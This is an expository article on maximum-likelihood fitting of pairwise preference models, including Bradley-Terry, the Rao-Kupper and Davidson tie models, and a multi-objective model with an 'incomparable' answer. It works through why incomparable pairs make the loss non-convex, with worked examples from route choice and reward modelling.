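# Local optima in preference models fitted by maximum likelihood, and what random restarts and ensembles do about them

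## Fitting a preference model to pairwise comparisons

A preference model assigns a probability to each answer a judge might give when comparing two options. Statisticians use such models to rank tennis and chess players from match results, and AI developers use them to turn human judgements of chatbot responses into a training signal. Fitting one by maximum likelihood means searching for the parameters that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. If the judge must always pick a winner and a simple formula scores each option, all the points where the search can settle are equally good. But if judges may also call two options incomparable because each is better in a different respect, the search can settle at many different points, some worse than others, depending on where it began. Two common responses are to restart the search from new random points and to combine several fitted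 models.

### From judgements to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out to teach simulated robots and Atari-playing agents tasks for which nobody had written down a numerical goal. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent's behaviour. A contractor could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say that they could not be compared. The dataset stored each judgement as the two clips and a pair of weights: (1, 0) if the first clip won, (0, 1) if the second did, and (½, ½) for a tie. Pairs judged incomparable were left out.

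The researchers used these records to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores an option. Their model was a neural network that scored every moment of behaviour, and a clip's score was the sum of its moments' scores. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the agent to raise the predicted score. Meanwhile, the agent's new behaviour supplied new clips, and the contractors' new answers refined the reward model. This approach saved human time, because contractors judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour and the reward model scored the rest. The contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison and between half an hour and five hours per task.

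With language models, the option is usually a prompt together with a response. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with public leaderboards that rank whole chatbots. One such leaderboard has more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot, which is plenty to estimate a score for each. A single response typically appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate a separate score for it. The reward model therefore has to compute the score from features of the text, and the parameters to fit are those of this computation.

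### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Nearly all of this work rests on one formula. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave it its standard form in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each option has one number, its utility u. For options A and B, write δ = u(A) − u(B) for the utility difference. The Bradley-Terry model sets

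P(A preferred to B) = σ(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through ½ at δ = 0. Equivalently, the odds in favour of A are e^δ to one. The predictions depend only on differences between utilities, so adding the same constant to every utility changes none of them. Modellers usually fix this constant by requiring the utilities to sum to zero.

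The loss for one recorded answer is its negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the judge preferred A, the loss is −log σ(δ) = log(1 + e^(−δ)). If the judge preferred B, it is log(1 + e^δ). The loss of a dataset is the sum of the losses for its answers, and the parameters that minimise it are those that make the data most probable.

If u(A) = 2 and u(B) = 1, then δ = 1 and the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the judge chooses A and 1.31 if the judge chooses B. If four judges see the pair and three choose A, the total loss as a function of δ is 3 log(1 + e^(−δ)) + log(1 + e^δ). This is 2.77 at δ = 0, 2.25 at δ = 1 and 2.51 at δ = 2. Setting the slope to zero gives σ(δ) = ¾, so the best fit is δ = log 3, about 1.10, and it reproduces the observed share of three in four.

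### Why this fit has no false endings

A function f is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. In symbols, for any x and y and any λ between 0 and 1,

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y).

A local optimum is a parameter setting that no small change improves, though a distant setting may be better. If the loss is convex, every local optimum is also a global one. To see why, suppose a convex loss f had a local optimum x and another point y with a strictly lower loss. The straight line from (x, f(x)) to (y, f(y)) would slope downwards, and the graph of f between x and y would lie on or below it. The loss would then be lower than f(x) at points arbitrarily close to x, so x could not be a local optimum. A method that keeps reducing a convex loss until it reaches a local optimum has therefore found the lowest possible value.

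The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the score difference δ, because the second derivative of log(1 + e^(−δ)) is σ(δ)(1 − σ(δ)), which is positive for every δ. The loss for the opposite answer has the same second derivative, and a sum of convex functions is convex, so the total loss over all comparisons is convex in the score differences too.

The inequality above holds for δ, but training adjusts the model's parameters. In the simplest reward model, the utility is a weighted sum of known features, u = w·φ, where φ might list a route's duration and accident rate and w holds the weights to be learned. The utility difference is then δ = w·(φ(A) − φ(B)), which is linear in w, so the midpoint between two weight settings gives the midpoint between their two values of δ. The inequality therefore also holds for w. *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback* (Bianconi, 2025), a Milan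 master's thesis on reward models with several objectives, states the same result. Sun and colleagues point out that fitting this model amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features.

A convex loss may have no minimum. If one option wins every comparison, raising its utility always lowers the loss, so the estimate grows without bound. Fang and colleagues cite a theorem that Lester Ford proved in 1957 for the model with one free utility per option. Once the sum of utilities is fixed, the best fit is finite and unique exactly when, for every split of the options into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten some option in the other. If the data don't meet this condition, a small penalty on large utilities restores a unique best fit.

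### Convex in what?

"The loss is convex" can mean that it is convex in the utility difference or that it is convex in the parameters, and one can be true without the other. Convexity in the utility difference depends on which answers the judge may give and on the formula for their probabilities. Convexity in the parameters also depends on how the reward model computes utilities.

Even with only two possible answers, a small change to the formula can make the loss non-convex in δ. Christiano and colleagues sensibly assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, because people make slips even when one clip is plainly better. The probability of preferring A becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(δ), so the loss when the judge prefers A never exceeds −log 0.05, about 3.0, however wrong the model is. A convex function that is bounded above on the whole line must be constant. This loss varies with δ, so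 it is not convex.

When the preference model is a neural network, the loss is not convex in the parameters, whatever answers the judge gives. For example, suppose the judge prefers A and the utility difference for the pair is δ = a·b, the product of two parameters, as in a network with two layers of one unit each. At a = b = 2 and at a = b = −2, the difference is 4 and the loss is 0.02. Halfway between these points, at a = b = 0, the difference is 0 and the loss is 0.69, whereas a convex loss would be at most 0.02 there. The non-convexity comes from how the network maps parameters to utility, not from the judge or the Bradley-Terry formula.

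A basin is the set of starting points from which a given training method reaches the same local optimum, or the same connected set of equally good optima. In the toy example with the four judges, the loss is lowest wherever a·b = log 3. This curve has two separate branches, one with both parameters positive and one with both negative. Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction of steepest decrease, ends on the positive branch if a + b starts above zero and on the negative branch if it starts below zero. The two branches make identical predictions, so the choice of basin is harmless here. A non-convex loss can have bad local optima, but it does not always have them.

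For real networks, nobody can usually tell how much harm it does to stop at a local optimum. Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that training finds the global minimum, and their bound on a reward model's prediction error applies only when the trained model's loss is close enough to that minimum. A linear reward is therefore better for studying the effect of the judge's answers alone, because Bradley-Terry fitting is then convex and any trouble that appears as the list of answers grows must come from the new answers.

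### Equally good, or better in different ways

Suppose a driver is asked which of two routes is better, a fast one with a bad accident record or a slow, safe one, and she declines to rank them. She may be indifferent, meaning that the routes are tied and equally good to her. Any small advantage should then settle the choice, so she would pick the fast route if it became a minute faster. She may instead find the routes incomparable, meaning that each is better on some objective and she ranks neither above the other. In that case, saving a minute on the fast route changes nothing, because the slow route is still safer.

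One number per route cannot express the difference. For example, the fast route might score (3, 1) on speed and safety, and the slow route (1, 3). Both scores add up to 4, so the routes tie in a model that uses only the total. Repairing the worst junction on the fast route raises its score to (3, 2). The repaired route is clearly better than the old one, but it is still less safe than the slow route, and the driver may still find those two incomparable. If a dataset records both hesitations as ties, the slow route must have the same utility as both the old and the repaired fast routes. If a third record has the repaired route beating the old one, no assignment of single utilities can satisfy all three records.

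Economists long ruled out such hesitation by assumption. The utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern includes the completeness axiom, which says that a rational person, given any two alternatives, prefers one or is indifferent. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a parallel theory that drops this axiom, which Aumann found hard to accept even as an ideal. Without any obvious error, someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery that gives coffee with a 75% chance and tea otherwise, prefer the lottery when the odds are reversed, and be unwilling to name the exact odds at which the two balance.

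The standard objection is that incomplete preferences can lead to bad trades. The driver might swap the slow route for the fast one, then swap that for a slightly longer version of the slow one, and end up with something plainly worse than what she started with. She can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up, a rule that overrides none of her clear preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers reject completeness as a requirement, arguing that rationality constrains the judgements a person holds but does not oblige her to hold one on every question. Most decision theorists do make the weaker demand that her preferences could be completed without breaking the other rules.

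The driver meets that weaker demand because of how preferences like hers can be represented. Aumann's theory kept a single utility function, which ranks x above y whenever the person prefers x but may also do so when she has no preference. Identifying the pairs she does not rank requires several functions. *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (Ok, 2002) gives conditions under which a vector of utilities represents an incomplete preference; they cover relations that are "not too incomplete". *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok) does the same for preferences over lotteries, using a set of utility functions. Under such a vector, one option is better than another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, a rule called Pareto dominance. Equal vectors mean indifference, and two options are incomparable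 if each is better on some objective. Adding up the objectives with positive weights gives a complete ranking that agrees with every clear preference, which is all the weaker demand requires.

So a refusal to rank can show where objectives conflict, but it can also be noise. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, distinguish hesitation caused by real conflict from hesitation caused by an ambiguous question, missing information or a careless judge. The label alone does not show the cause. In the 2017 experiments, for instance, the clips generally began from different situations, and a contractor could reasonably have found two of them hard to compare for that reason alone.

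Common practice treats incomparable pairs as noise. Christiano's team dropped them, and Bianconi describes the same practice in language model training, where completeness and brevity can conflict and the pairs annotators leave undecided are discarded. Without those pairs, one utility per option is enough to represent any consistent set of answers, and a linear Bradley-Terry fit stays convex. But dropping them also removes the evidence that there was more than one objective to learn. Drago and colleagues keep the pairs by adding "incomparable" as a fourth answer beside better, worse and indifferent. Their loss is no longer convex in the utility difference, and they prove that this is unavoidable for any model that treats the four answers sensibly.

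## Why incomparable pairs make the loss non-convex

Suppose a model tracks two utility differences for the driver's routes, one for speed and one for safety. If route A is much faster and much more dangerous than route B, she will probably call them incomparable. She will probably say the same if A is much slower and much safer, since this is the same kind of choice with the routes swapped. Halfway between these cases, the routes are equal in both respects, and she should call them a tie. Along the straight line between the two cases, the probability of "incomparable" therefore falls and then rises. The loss on that answer rises and then falls, which a convex loss cannot do.

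That is nearly the whole argument. What remains is how much one has to assume about the judge to make it watertight.

### A first version, with certain answers

Bianconi made the argument in his thesis under strong assumptions. Let δ be the vector of utility differences, with one entry for each of d objectives. The probability of "better" must approach 1 as every entry of δ goes to infinity, and the probability of "worse" must approach 1 as every entry goes to minus infinity. The probability of "indifferent" must approach 1 as δ approaches zero. The probability of "incomparable" must approach 1 as the entries grow in magnitude with mixed signs, and it must be 0 whenever all the entries are equal, because a single utility would then describe the pair just as well. A sixth condition stops the probabilities from oscillating between these cases.

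Let δ = (x, −x) and let g(x) be the loss on the answer "incomparable". When x is far from zero in either direction, the probability of that answer is close to 1, so g(x) and g(−x) are close to 0. At x = 0 the probability is 0 and the loss is infinite. Convexity would require g(0) to be at most the average of g(x) and g(−x), which is finite, so g is not convex.

These assumptions are too strong to cover the models people fit. Real judges are never certain, and the usual way of turning scores into probabilities never gives any answer a probability of exactly 0. Bianconi's Model A, the direct ancestor of the 2026 model, violates his fifth condition because it gives "incomparable" a small positive probability even when all objectives agree. That probability approaches 0 only as one of the model's constants goes to infinity, so his theorem does not strictly apply to Model A. He showed that its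 loss is non-convex by plotting the loss for a single incomparable pair as two weights vary. By his formula, that loss is about 2.63 where the two weights sum to 0, and it falls towards 1.31 as their sum moves away from 0 in either direction.

### Asking only for the likeliest answer

Drago, Bianconi and colleagues (2026) assume much less in *Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They specify only which answer must be most likely in a few limiting cases, not how probable any answer must be.

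Let f(≻|δ), f(≺|δ), f(≈|δ) and f(∥|δ) be the probabilities that the judge prefers A to B, prefers B to A, is indifferent between them, or finds them incomparable. These probabilities add up to 1 and depend on the two options only through δ. Let t be any list of d entries, each +1 or −1, that contains both signs. With two objectives, t is (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

| Case | Utility difference | Likeliest answer |
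|---|---|---|
| A wins on every objective by an ever larger margin | δ = x(1, …, 1), x → +∞ | better (≻) |
| A loses on every objective by an ever larger margin | δ = x(1, …, 1), x → −∞ | worse (≺) |
| The options are equal on every objective | δ → (0, …, 0) | indifferent (≈) |
| The objectives conflict ever more strongly | δ = xt, x → +∞ | incomparable (∥) |

In each case the four probabilities must converge, and one answer must end up strictly more likely than each of the other three. This requirement is weak, since a model that gives "incomparable" 28% and each other answer 24% under extreme conflict would meet it.

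With two or more objectives, no model can both meet these requirements and have a loss that is convex in δ for all four answers (their Proposition 2.1).

### The proof

Suppose such a model exists, and let δ = xt for a fixed mixed-sign list t, with x running from −∞ to +∞. A convex function is convex along any straight line, so all four losses are convex in x. Both ends of the line are extreme conflicts, because reversing every sign in t gives another mixed-sign list.

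The proof repeatedly uses the fact that the slope of a convex function never decreases as x increases. If the function rises between two points, it must keep rising at least as steeply from then on, so it tends to infinity. A convex loss with a finite limit as x → +∞ can therefore never rise. In terms of probabilities, if an answer's probability has a positive limit as x → +∞, it can never decrease as x increases. By the symmetric argument, if the probability has a positive limit as x → −∞, it can never increase as x increases. An answer whose probability has a positive limit at both ends must therefore have the same probability for every x.

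1. "Incomparable" is the likeliest of four answers at both ends, so its limit there is above ¼. It therefore has a constant probability p along the whole line, and p is above ¼.
2. At x = 0, "indifferent" must be likelier than "incomparable". The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so p is below ½.
3. "Indifferent" must vanish at both ends. If it had a positive limit on the right, it could not become less likely between x = 0 and there, so its limit would be above p. But "incomparable" has to win at the end, and its probability is only p. The same holds on the left.
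4. At each end, then, "better" and "worse" share the remaining 1 − p. Each must stay below p, so each must be above 1 − 2p, which step 2 makes positive.
5. "Better" and "worse" now have positive limits at both ends too, so they are also constant. With three of the four probabilities constant, the last is constant as well. "Indifferent" vanishes at the ends, so it must be 0 everywhere, yet at x = 0 it has to be above p. This is a contradiction, and no such model exists.

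Unlike Bianconi's earlier argument, this one does not show which answer has the non-convex loss. A model could keep "incomparable" at 40% along the whole line, while "indifferent" falls from 50% in the middle to 0 at the ends and "better" and "worse" each rise from 5% to 30%. The loss on "incomparable" would then be flat, and therefore convex. But the loss on "better" would be non-convex, because it would be 3.0 in the middle and about 1.2 at either end.

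### The multi-objective Bradley-Terry model

Drago and colleagues then propose a particular model that meets the requirements, the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model (MOBT). It computes a score h for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^h for one answer by the sum of e^h over all four. The scores are

- h(≻) = (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- h(≺) = −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
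- h(≈) = α
- h(∥) = γ‖δ − δ̄‖ + β

Here δ̄ is the average of δ over the objectives, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. Subtracting δ̄ from each entry of δ gives the conflict component, δ − δ̄. For δ = (3, 3) it is zero. For δ = (5, 3) it is (1, −1), with length 1.41. For δ = (4, −4) the average is zero, so the conflict component is the whole vector, with length 5.66.

The constant α controls how readily the judge declares a tie, β is her baseline tendency to answer "incomparable" even when nothing conflicts, and γ is how quickly conflict raises that tendency. With a single objective there is no conflict component. If α and β also go to −∞, the judge never answers "tie" or "incomparable", and the probability of "better" becomes e^(δ/2) / (e^(δ/2) + e^(−δ/2)) = σ(δ), the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula.

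MOBT meets the four requirements whenever α > 0 ≥ β and

γ > (d − 2)√d / (4√(d − 1)).

The condition on α and β makes a tie the most likely answer at δ = 0, where the other three scores are 0, 0 and β. The lower bound on γ matters most when one objective opposes all the others. With three objectives and δ = x(1, 1, −1), the score for "better" grows as 0.5x and the length of the conflict component as 1.63x, so γ has to exceed about 0.31 for "incomparable" to become the most likely answer. With two objectives, any positive γ is enough, because equal and opposite advantages cancel in the sum.

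γ also has an upper bound if the model is to respect Pareto dominance, so that "better" is likelier than "incomparable" whenever A dominates B. None of the four requirements guarantees this, because they cover only extreme or exactly equal cases. Drago and colleagues show that MOBT guarantees it when γ is also below √d / (2√(d − 1)), which is 0.71 for two objectives and 0.61 for three.

This bound is needed because the conflict component measures how unevenly the advantages are spread, not whether they point in opposite directions. For δ = (10, 0), option A is behind on nothing, but the conflict component has length 7.07 and the score for "better" is 5. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the model would therefore rate "incomparable" as more likely than "better". Another version of the paper leaves out γ and divides the sum by 2d instead of 2, which lowers the score for "better" to 2.5 and makes the mismatch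 worse.

With four objectives, the lower and upper bounds on γ meet at 0.58, and with more than four, the lower bound exceeds the upper. So no value of γ satisfies both once there are more than three objectives. This is a defect of MOBT's formula for conflict, and other four-answer models may not have it.

Comparisons cannot determine γ, because doubling the conflict component of every utility vector and halving γ leaves all four scores unchanged. Drago and colleagues therefore fix γ before fitting the other parameters.

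### Three convex losses and one that is not

For any answer, the MOBT loss has two parts:

loss = −h(answer) + log(e^h(≻) + e^h(≺) + e^h(≈) + e^h(∥)).

The logarithm is the same for every answer, and it is convex in δ. The log of a sum of exponentials is convex and rises with each of its arguments, so it stays convex when each argument is a convex function. All four scores are convex in δ. Two are linear, one is constant, and the length of the conflict component is convex because vector length is a convex function.

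The four losses therefore differ only in −h. If the judge answered "better" or "worse", −h is linear, and if she answered "indifferent", it is constant. Adding either to the convex logarithm term keeps the loss convex. But if she answered "incomparable", −h contains −γ‖δ − δ̄‖, which is concave. The logarithm term may not curve upwards enough to offset this, so the loss can be non-convex.

With linear utilities, any function that is convex in δ is also convex in the weights. MOBT therefore has a convex loss when it is fitted only to preferences and ties, even with several objectives. The loss becomes non-convex when the dataset also contains pairs labelled "incomparable".

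### A hill with a valley on each side

An example with one pair of options, two objectives, and α = 1, β = 0 and γ = ½ shows the effect. These values satisfy both bounds on γ. Let δ = (s, −s), so that A leads by s on one objective and trails by s on the other. The scores for "better" and "worse" are 0, the score for "indifferent" is 1, and the conflict component has length √2·|s|. The probability of "incomparable" is therefore e^(|s|/√2) / (2 + e + e^(|s|/√2)).

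| δ | Probability of "incomparable" | Loss on that answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.17 | 1.74 |
| (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| (2, −2) or (−2, 2) | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| (4, −4) or (−4, 4) | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| (8, −8) or (−8, 8) | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The point (0, 0) is midway between (4, −4) and (−4, 4). A convex loss could be at most 0.25 there, but this one is 1.74.

The hill has a sharp peak because the length of the conflict component has a corner at zero. On either side of the peak, the curve is convex and falls towards 0 without reaching it. In the direction of agreement, the loss instead rises to 2.42 at δ = (2, 2) and 4.07 at (4, 4), because the model predicts a clear preference there. Over the plane of utility differences, the loss therefore forms a ridge along the diagonal where both differences are equal. The ridge is lowest at (0, 0) and has a valley on each side.

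The loss for a single pair labelled "incomparable" has two valleys separated by a ridge. In one valley, A is better than B on the first objective and worse on the second, and in the other the reverse holds. Both fit the label equally well. Gradient descent on this one label goes down whichever side of the ridge it starts on.

Fitting to a single answer also pushes the utilities apart without limit, but a mix of answers prevents this. Suppose ten judges see the same pair, and five call it incomparable, two prefer A, two prefer B and one calls it a tie. The loss then has two lowest points, at roughly (2.2, −2.2) and (−2.2, 2.2), where the model predicts "incomparable" half the time, matching the judges' answers. At both points the total loss is 2.75 lower than at (0, 0).

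### Which requirement could a critic reject?

The proof assumes that a tie is the most likely answer at equality and that "incomparable" is the most likely answer at both ends of one line of conflict. It doesn't use the requirements about clear winners. With three or more objectives, a critic might reasonably object that a judge would side with two objectives against one. But the proof still holds unless the requirement about "incomparable" fails along every line of conflict.

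A more basic objection is that people may decline to choose for some other reason. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. Both groups in the study answered 15 questions, but one group of 62 could answer "flip a coin", while the other group of 60 had to choose. When people had to choose, the more popular patient in each question received 83% of the votes. With the coin option, the figure was 89% if coin flips are dropped and 77% if each counts as half a vote for each patient. The researchers rejected both readings statistically, so a refusal to choose could not be treated as a missing answer or simply as a tie.

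McElfresh and colleagues list three families of reasons why people decline to choose between two options: the options are too close, both are too bad or too good, or each has its own strengths. They define scores for each family. If people decline only because the options are close, the scores can all be linear in the utility difference, and the loss is convex. If people decline because both options are bad, their response depends on the utilities themselves, not just on the difference, so Proposition 2.1 does not apply.

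The loss in the researchers' conflict model does have a hill. The model's score for preferring an option is its smallest advantage on any feature, and the score for declining is a constant λ. With two features and λ = 0, the loss on declining is 0.04 at both (4, −4) and (−4, 4), but 1.10 at (0, 0), midway between them. This model has only three answers and uses a different formula from MOBT, so the hill does not depend on how MOBT measures conflict.

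Some behavioural evidence supports treating conflict and ties as separate reasons for hesitating. Drago and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted, and 1997 work by Ravi Dhar in which they did so when the options were similarly attractive. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 people talked through three comparisons each. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, and eight did so at least twice. Hesitation is common, but these counts do not show how reliably people would sort it into "tie" and "incomparable" on a form. If they confused the two often enough, a tie might no longer be the likeliest answer at equality, and the proof would lose one of its premises. Models that merge the two answers can keep a convex loss, but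 they no longer separate indifference from conflict.

The proof relies on what happens at infinity, but real utilities are bounded. On a limited range, all four losses can be convex along a line while the likeliest answers are still the right ones. Suppose "incomparable" has probability 40% everywhere between two opposite points of strong conflict. "Better" rises exponentially from 1% through about 6% in the middle to 39%, "worse" does the reverse, and "indifferent" gets the rest, which is 20% at the ends and about 48% in the middle. But this judge is lopsided. When the objectives conflict strongly and she does choose, she nearly always chooses the option that is better on the first objective.

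This loophole is not available to a model that treats two objectives alike and ignores the order in which the options appear. In such a model, "better", "worse" and "incomparable" each have the same probability at both ends of the line. If the loss is convex, none of the three can be less likely in the middle than at the ends, so "indifferent" cannot be more likely there. Since "indifferent" is less likely than "incomparable" at the ends, it must also be less likely in the middle, where it should be the most likely answer. The argument does not rely on limits at infinity, and it applies to MOBT with two objectives at any finite range of utilities.

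### Non-convex does not mean bad

The proposition removes a guarantee, but it does not show that any dataset has a bad local optimum, or even more than one optimum. Suppose that only one of the ten judges answers "incomparable", while four prefer A, four prefer B and one calls it a tie. The total loss is still not convex, because it is about 39.7 at δ = (4, 4) but 39.2 at both (8, 0) and (0, 8), whose midpoint is (4, 4). Yet its only local optimum is at (0, 0), because the 10% of judges who answer "incomparable" is less than the 17% that the model predicts when there is no conflict. Gradient descent would reach that optimum from any starting point.

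Even when half the judges answer "incomparable" and the loss has two valleys, both are equally deep. Swapping the names of the two objectives turns one valley into the other without changing MOBT's predictions. A single pair therefore cannot trap the search in a poor fit here.

With several pairs this protection is weaker, because the same weights determine all their utility differences. Two incomparable pairs have four combinations of sides. Swapping the objectives flips both pairs at once, so the four combinations reduce to two that can make different predictions. One of these may agree with the judge's other answers much better than the other, and a search that starts in the worse one may have to pass through parameters with higher loss to reach the better one. Whether it gets stuck depends on the data. Bianconi found that robust optimisers usually recovered the best parameters in his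 experiments, despite the non-convex loss.

A non-convex loss can still be tractable. With two objectives and γ fixed, the MOBT loss for an incomparable pair is convex on each side of its ridge, and Drago and colleagues use this to find the best fit, where one exists, by solving a finite number of convex problems. They leave open whether an efficient method exists for three or more objectives. The proposition matters less for a neural network reward model, because its loss is non-convex in the parameters even without incomparable pairs.

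## Preference models that keep a convex loss, and what they give up

Proposition 2.1 rules out a convex loss only for models that treat all four answers sensibly. Modellers who want a single best fit can drop an answer, merge it with another, or ask the judge a different question. Most models that do this are much older than the proposition. The test for each is how it handles a pair like the driver's two routes.

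### Dropping the undecided pairs

The simplest remedy, and a common one, is to drop every pair the judge declined to rank and fit Bradley-Terry to the rest. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, quote the developers of Llama 3 as discarding pairs with similar responses. This can discard much of the data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares candidate answers on up to four criteria in a fixed order of priority, and the first criterion on which they differ decides the preference. Only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons produced a preference, and the rest were discarded as ties. The priority order settles every conflict between criteria, so no pair in that dataset could be incomparable.

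If the driver answers as MOBT assumes, dropping the pairs she does not rank does less harm than one might expect, because her remaining answers follow an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of total utility. Let S = δ₁ + … + δ_d be the sum of the utility differences. MOBT's scores for "better" and "worse" are S/2 and −S/2, so the odds of "better" against "worse" are e^S to one, however strongly the objectives conflict. Among the pairs she ranks, the probability of "better" is σ(S), and with linear utilities the loss of this model is convex.

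The fit cannot distinguish utility differences of (1, 1) and (9, −7), because both sum to S = 2. Someone who will always weigh speed and safety equally loses only data, but anyone who may later want to give safety more weight also loses the information needed to do so.

This argument relies on Luce's choice axiom, which states that removing an answer leaves the odds between the other answers unchanged. The softmax formula assumes this axiom, but people's choices may violate it. In the kidney study by McElfresh and colleagues, the data did not support treating a coin flip as a missing answer.

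A model trained only on clear preferences can also be overconfident about pairs left out of its training. Chen and colleagues found this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's utility is a constant times the log of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training. After training on clear pairs alone, the model gave most tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1.

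### Recording them as ties

Statisticians have two standard ways to add a tie to Bradley-Terry. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed theirs in 1967, reasoning that a judge cannot perceive very small differences. Their model has a threshold η > 0:

- P(A preferred) = σ(δ − η)
- P(B preferred) = σ(−δ − η)
- P(tie) = (e^(2η) − 1) σ(δ − η) σ(−δ − η)

The loss on a tie is −log σ(δ − η) − log σ(−δ − η) − log(e^(2η) − 1). The first two terms are Bradley-Terry losses shifted by η, and the last does not depend on δ, so the loss is convex in δ.

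Roger Davidson objected in 1970 that this model violates Luce's axiom. With η = log 3, for example, equal options tie half the time, and at δ = 1 the odds of A against B are 4.35 to one, whereas Bradley-Terry gives 2.72. Davidson instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. A win for A, a win for B and a tie then have probabilities proportional to e^(δ/2), e^(−δ/2) and a constant ν. This is a softmax whose scores are linear in δ and log ν, so its loss is jointly convex in them. Drago and colleagues show that MOBT reduces to Davidson's model when there is one objective and β goes to −∞.

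Both tie models work well on real near-ties. Chen and colleagues built them into DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. For each source sentence, they sampled 32 translations and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They paired the best with the worst as a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tie. Performance fell when they gave the tied pairs to ordinary DPO as if one response had won. Using the same pairs with either tie model caused no such fall, and the trained model stayed closer to the original.

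They also used the fitted utilities to sort unseen translation pairs into clear preferences and ties. With the Rao-Kupper rule and the loosest of three settings for how tightly training held the model to the original, the results were:

| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO with Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% |

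These ties are pairs with nearly equal scores on a single scale, so the experiment does not show what happens when objectives conflict. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from applying a tie model to reward learning, and calls for human-labelled datasets that include ties.

Recording a conflict as a tie can distort the fit more than dropping it. A tie label pulls δ towards zero, which is right when two options are nearly equal but wrong when each is much better on a different objective. Suppose that S = 2 for a pair of routes, but the objectives conflict so strongly that the driver declines to choose 80% of the time. When she does choose, the odds are e² to one in favour of A. Dropping her refusals gives the correct value, δ = 2. Counting them as ties in Davidson's model, with ν = 2 (the value at which equal options tie half the time), gives a best fit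 of δ = 0.61. A larger ν would correct this pair, but the model uses the same ν for every pair in the dataset.

A single answer that covers both conflict and indifference can still be useful if the model keeps the objectives separate. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* simulates people who weigh several known features, which may conflict. Letting these simulated people report indecision substantially reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when they gave the same answer for conflict and indifference. So the harm comes more from representing both kinds of hesitation as a single utility difference than from giving them the same label.

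### A threshold for partial rankings

Other researchers have called two items "incomparable" when they are really nearly tied. In *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) model online workers who judge, for example, which of two photographed people is smiling more, and who may answer "I can't decide". Each item has one score. The worker perceives A's score minus B's, plus random noise, and chooses A if the result is above a threshold λ, chooses B if it is below −λ, and otherwise abstains.

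With logistic noise, this is the Rao-Kupper model with η = λ. Xu and colleagues prove that when the scores are constrained to sum to zero, the loss is strictly convex in the scores and the threshold together. Their theorem also covers normal and uniform noise. The threshold can therefore be learned from the abstentions, and the best fit is still unique.

Without noise, the model ranks A above B exactly when A's score is higher by more than λ. This gives a partial ranking, and it can represent more than a model in which ties require equal utilities. In the earlier records, the driver prefers the repaired fast route to the old one but ranks neither against the slow route. With λ = 1, scores of 0 for the old fast route, 0.8 for the slow route and 1.5 for the repaired fast route reproduce all three records.

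Now suppose the slow route also gets a shortcut that makes it clearly better than before, though still slower than either fast route. Its new score must be above 1.8, which is more than 1 above the old fast route's score. The model must then rank the improved slow route above the old fast one, which is wrong because the driver still sees a conflict between them.

No other choice of scores avoids this. Each improved route must score more than λ above its own old version, so these two differences add up to more than 2λ. If the driver also cannot rank either improved route against the other old route, each improved route scores at most λ above the other old route, and those two differences add up to at most 2λ. But both sums equal the total score of the improved routes minus the total score of the old ones, so they must be equal. A single scale with a threshold can therefore represent hesitation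 over small differences, but not a lasting conflict between two objectives.

### A constant score for "incomparable"

Bianconi looked for a convex model that starts from several objectives. A softmax model's loss is convex if every score is linear in δ, so he tried to replace the conflict term with a linear function. But the conflict term grows towards both ends of a line of conflict, while a linear function that rises towards one end falls towards the other. No linear function stays within a bounded distance of the conflict term, and the best linear function to use is a constant.

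"Incomparable" and "indifferent" would then both have constant scores, and the ratio of their probabilities would be the same for every pair. Bianconi therefore dropped "indifferent". His Model C has three scores:

- h(≻) = δ₁ + … + δ_d
- h(≺) = −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)
- h(∥) = α

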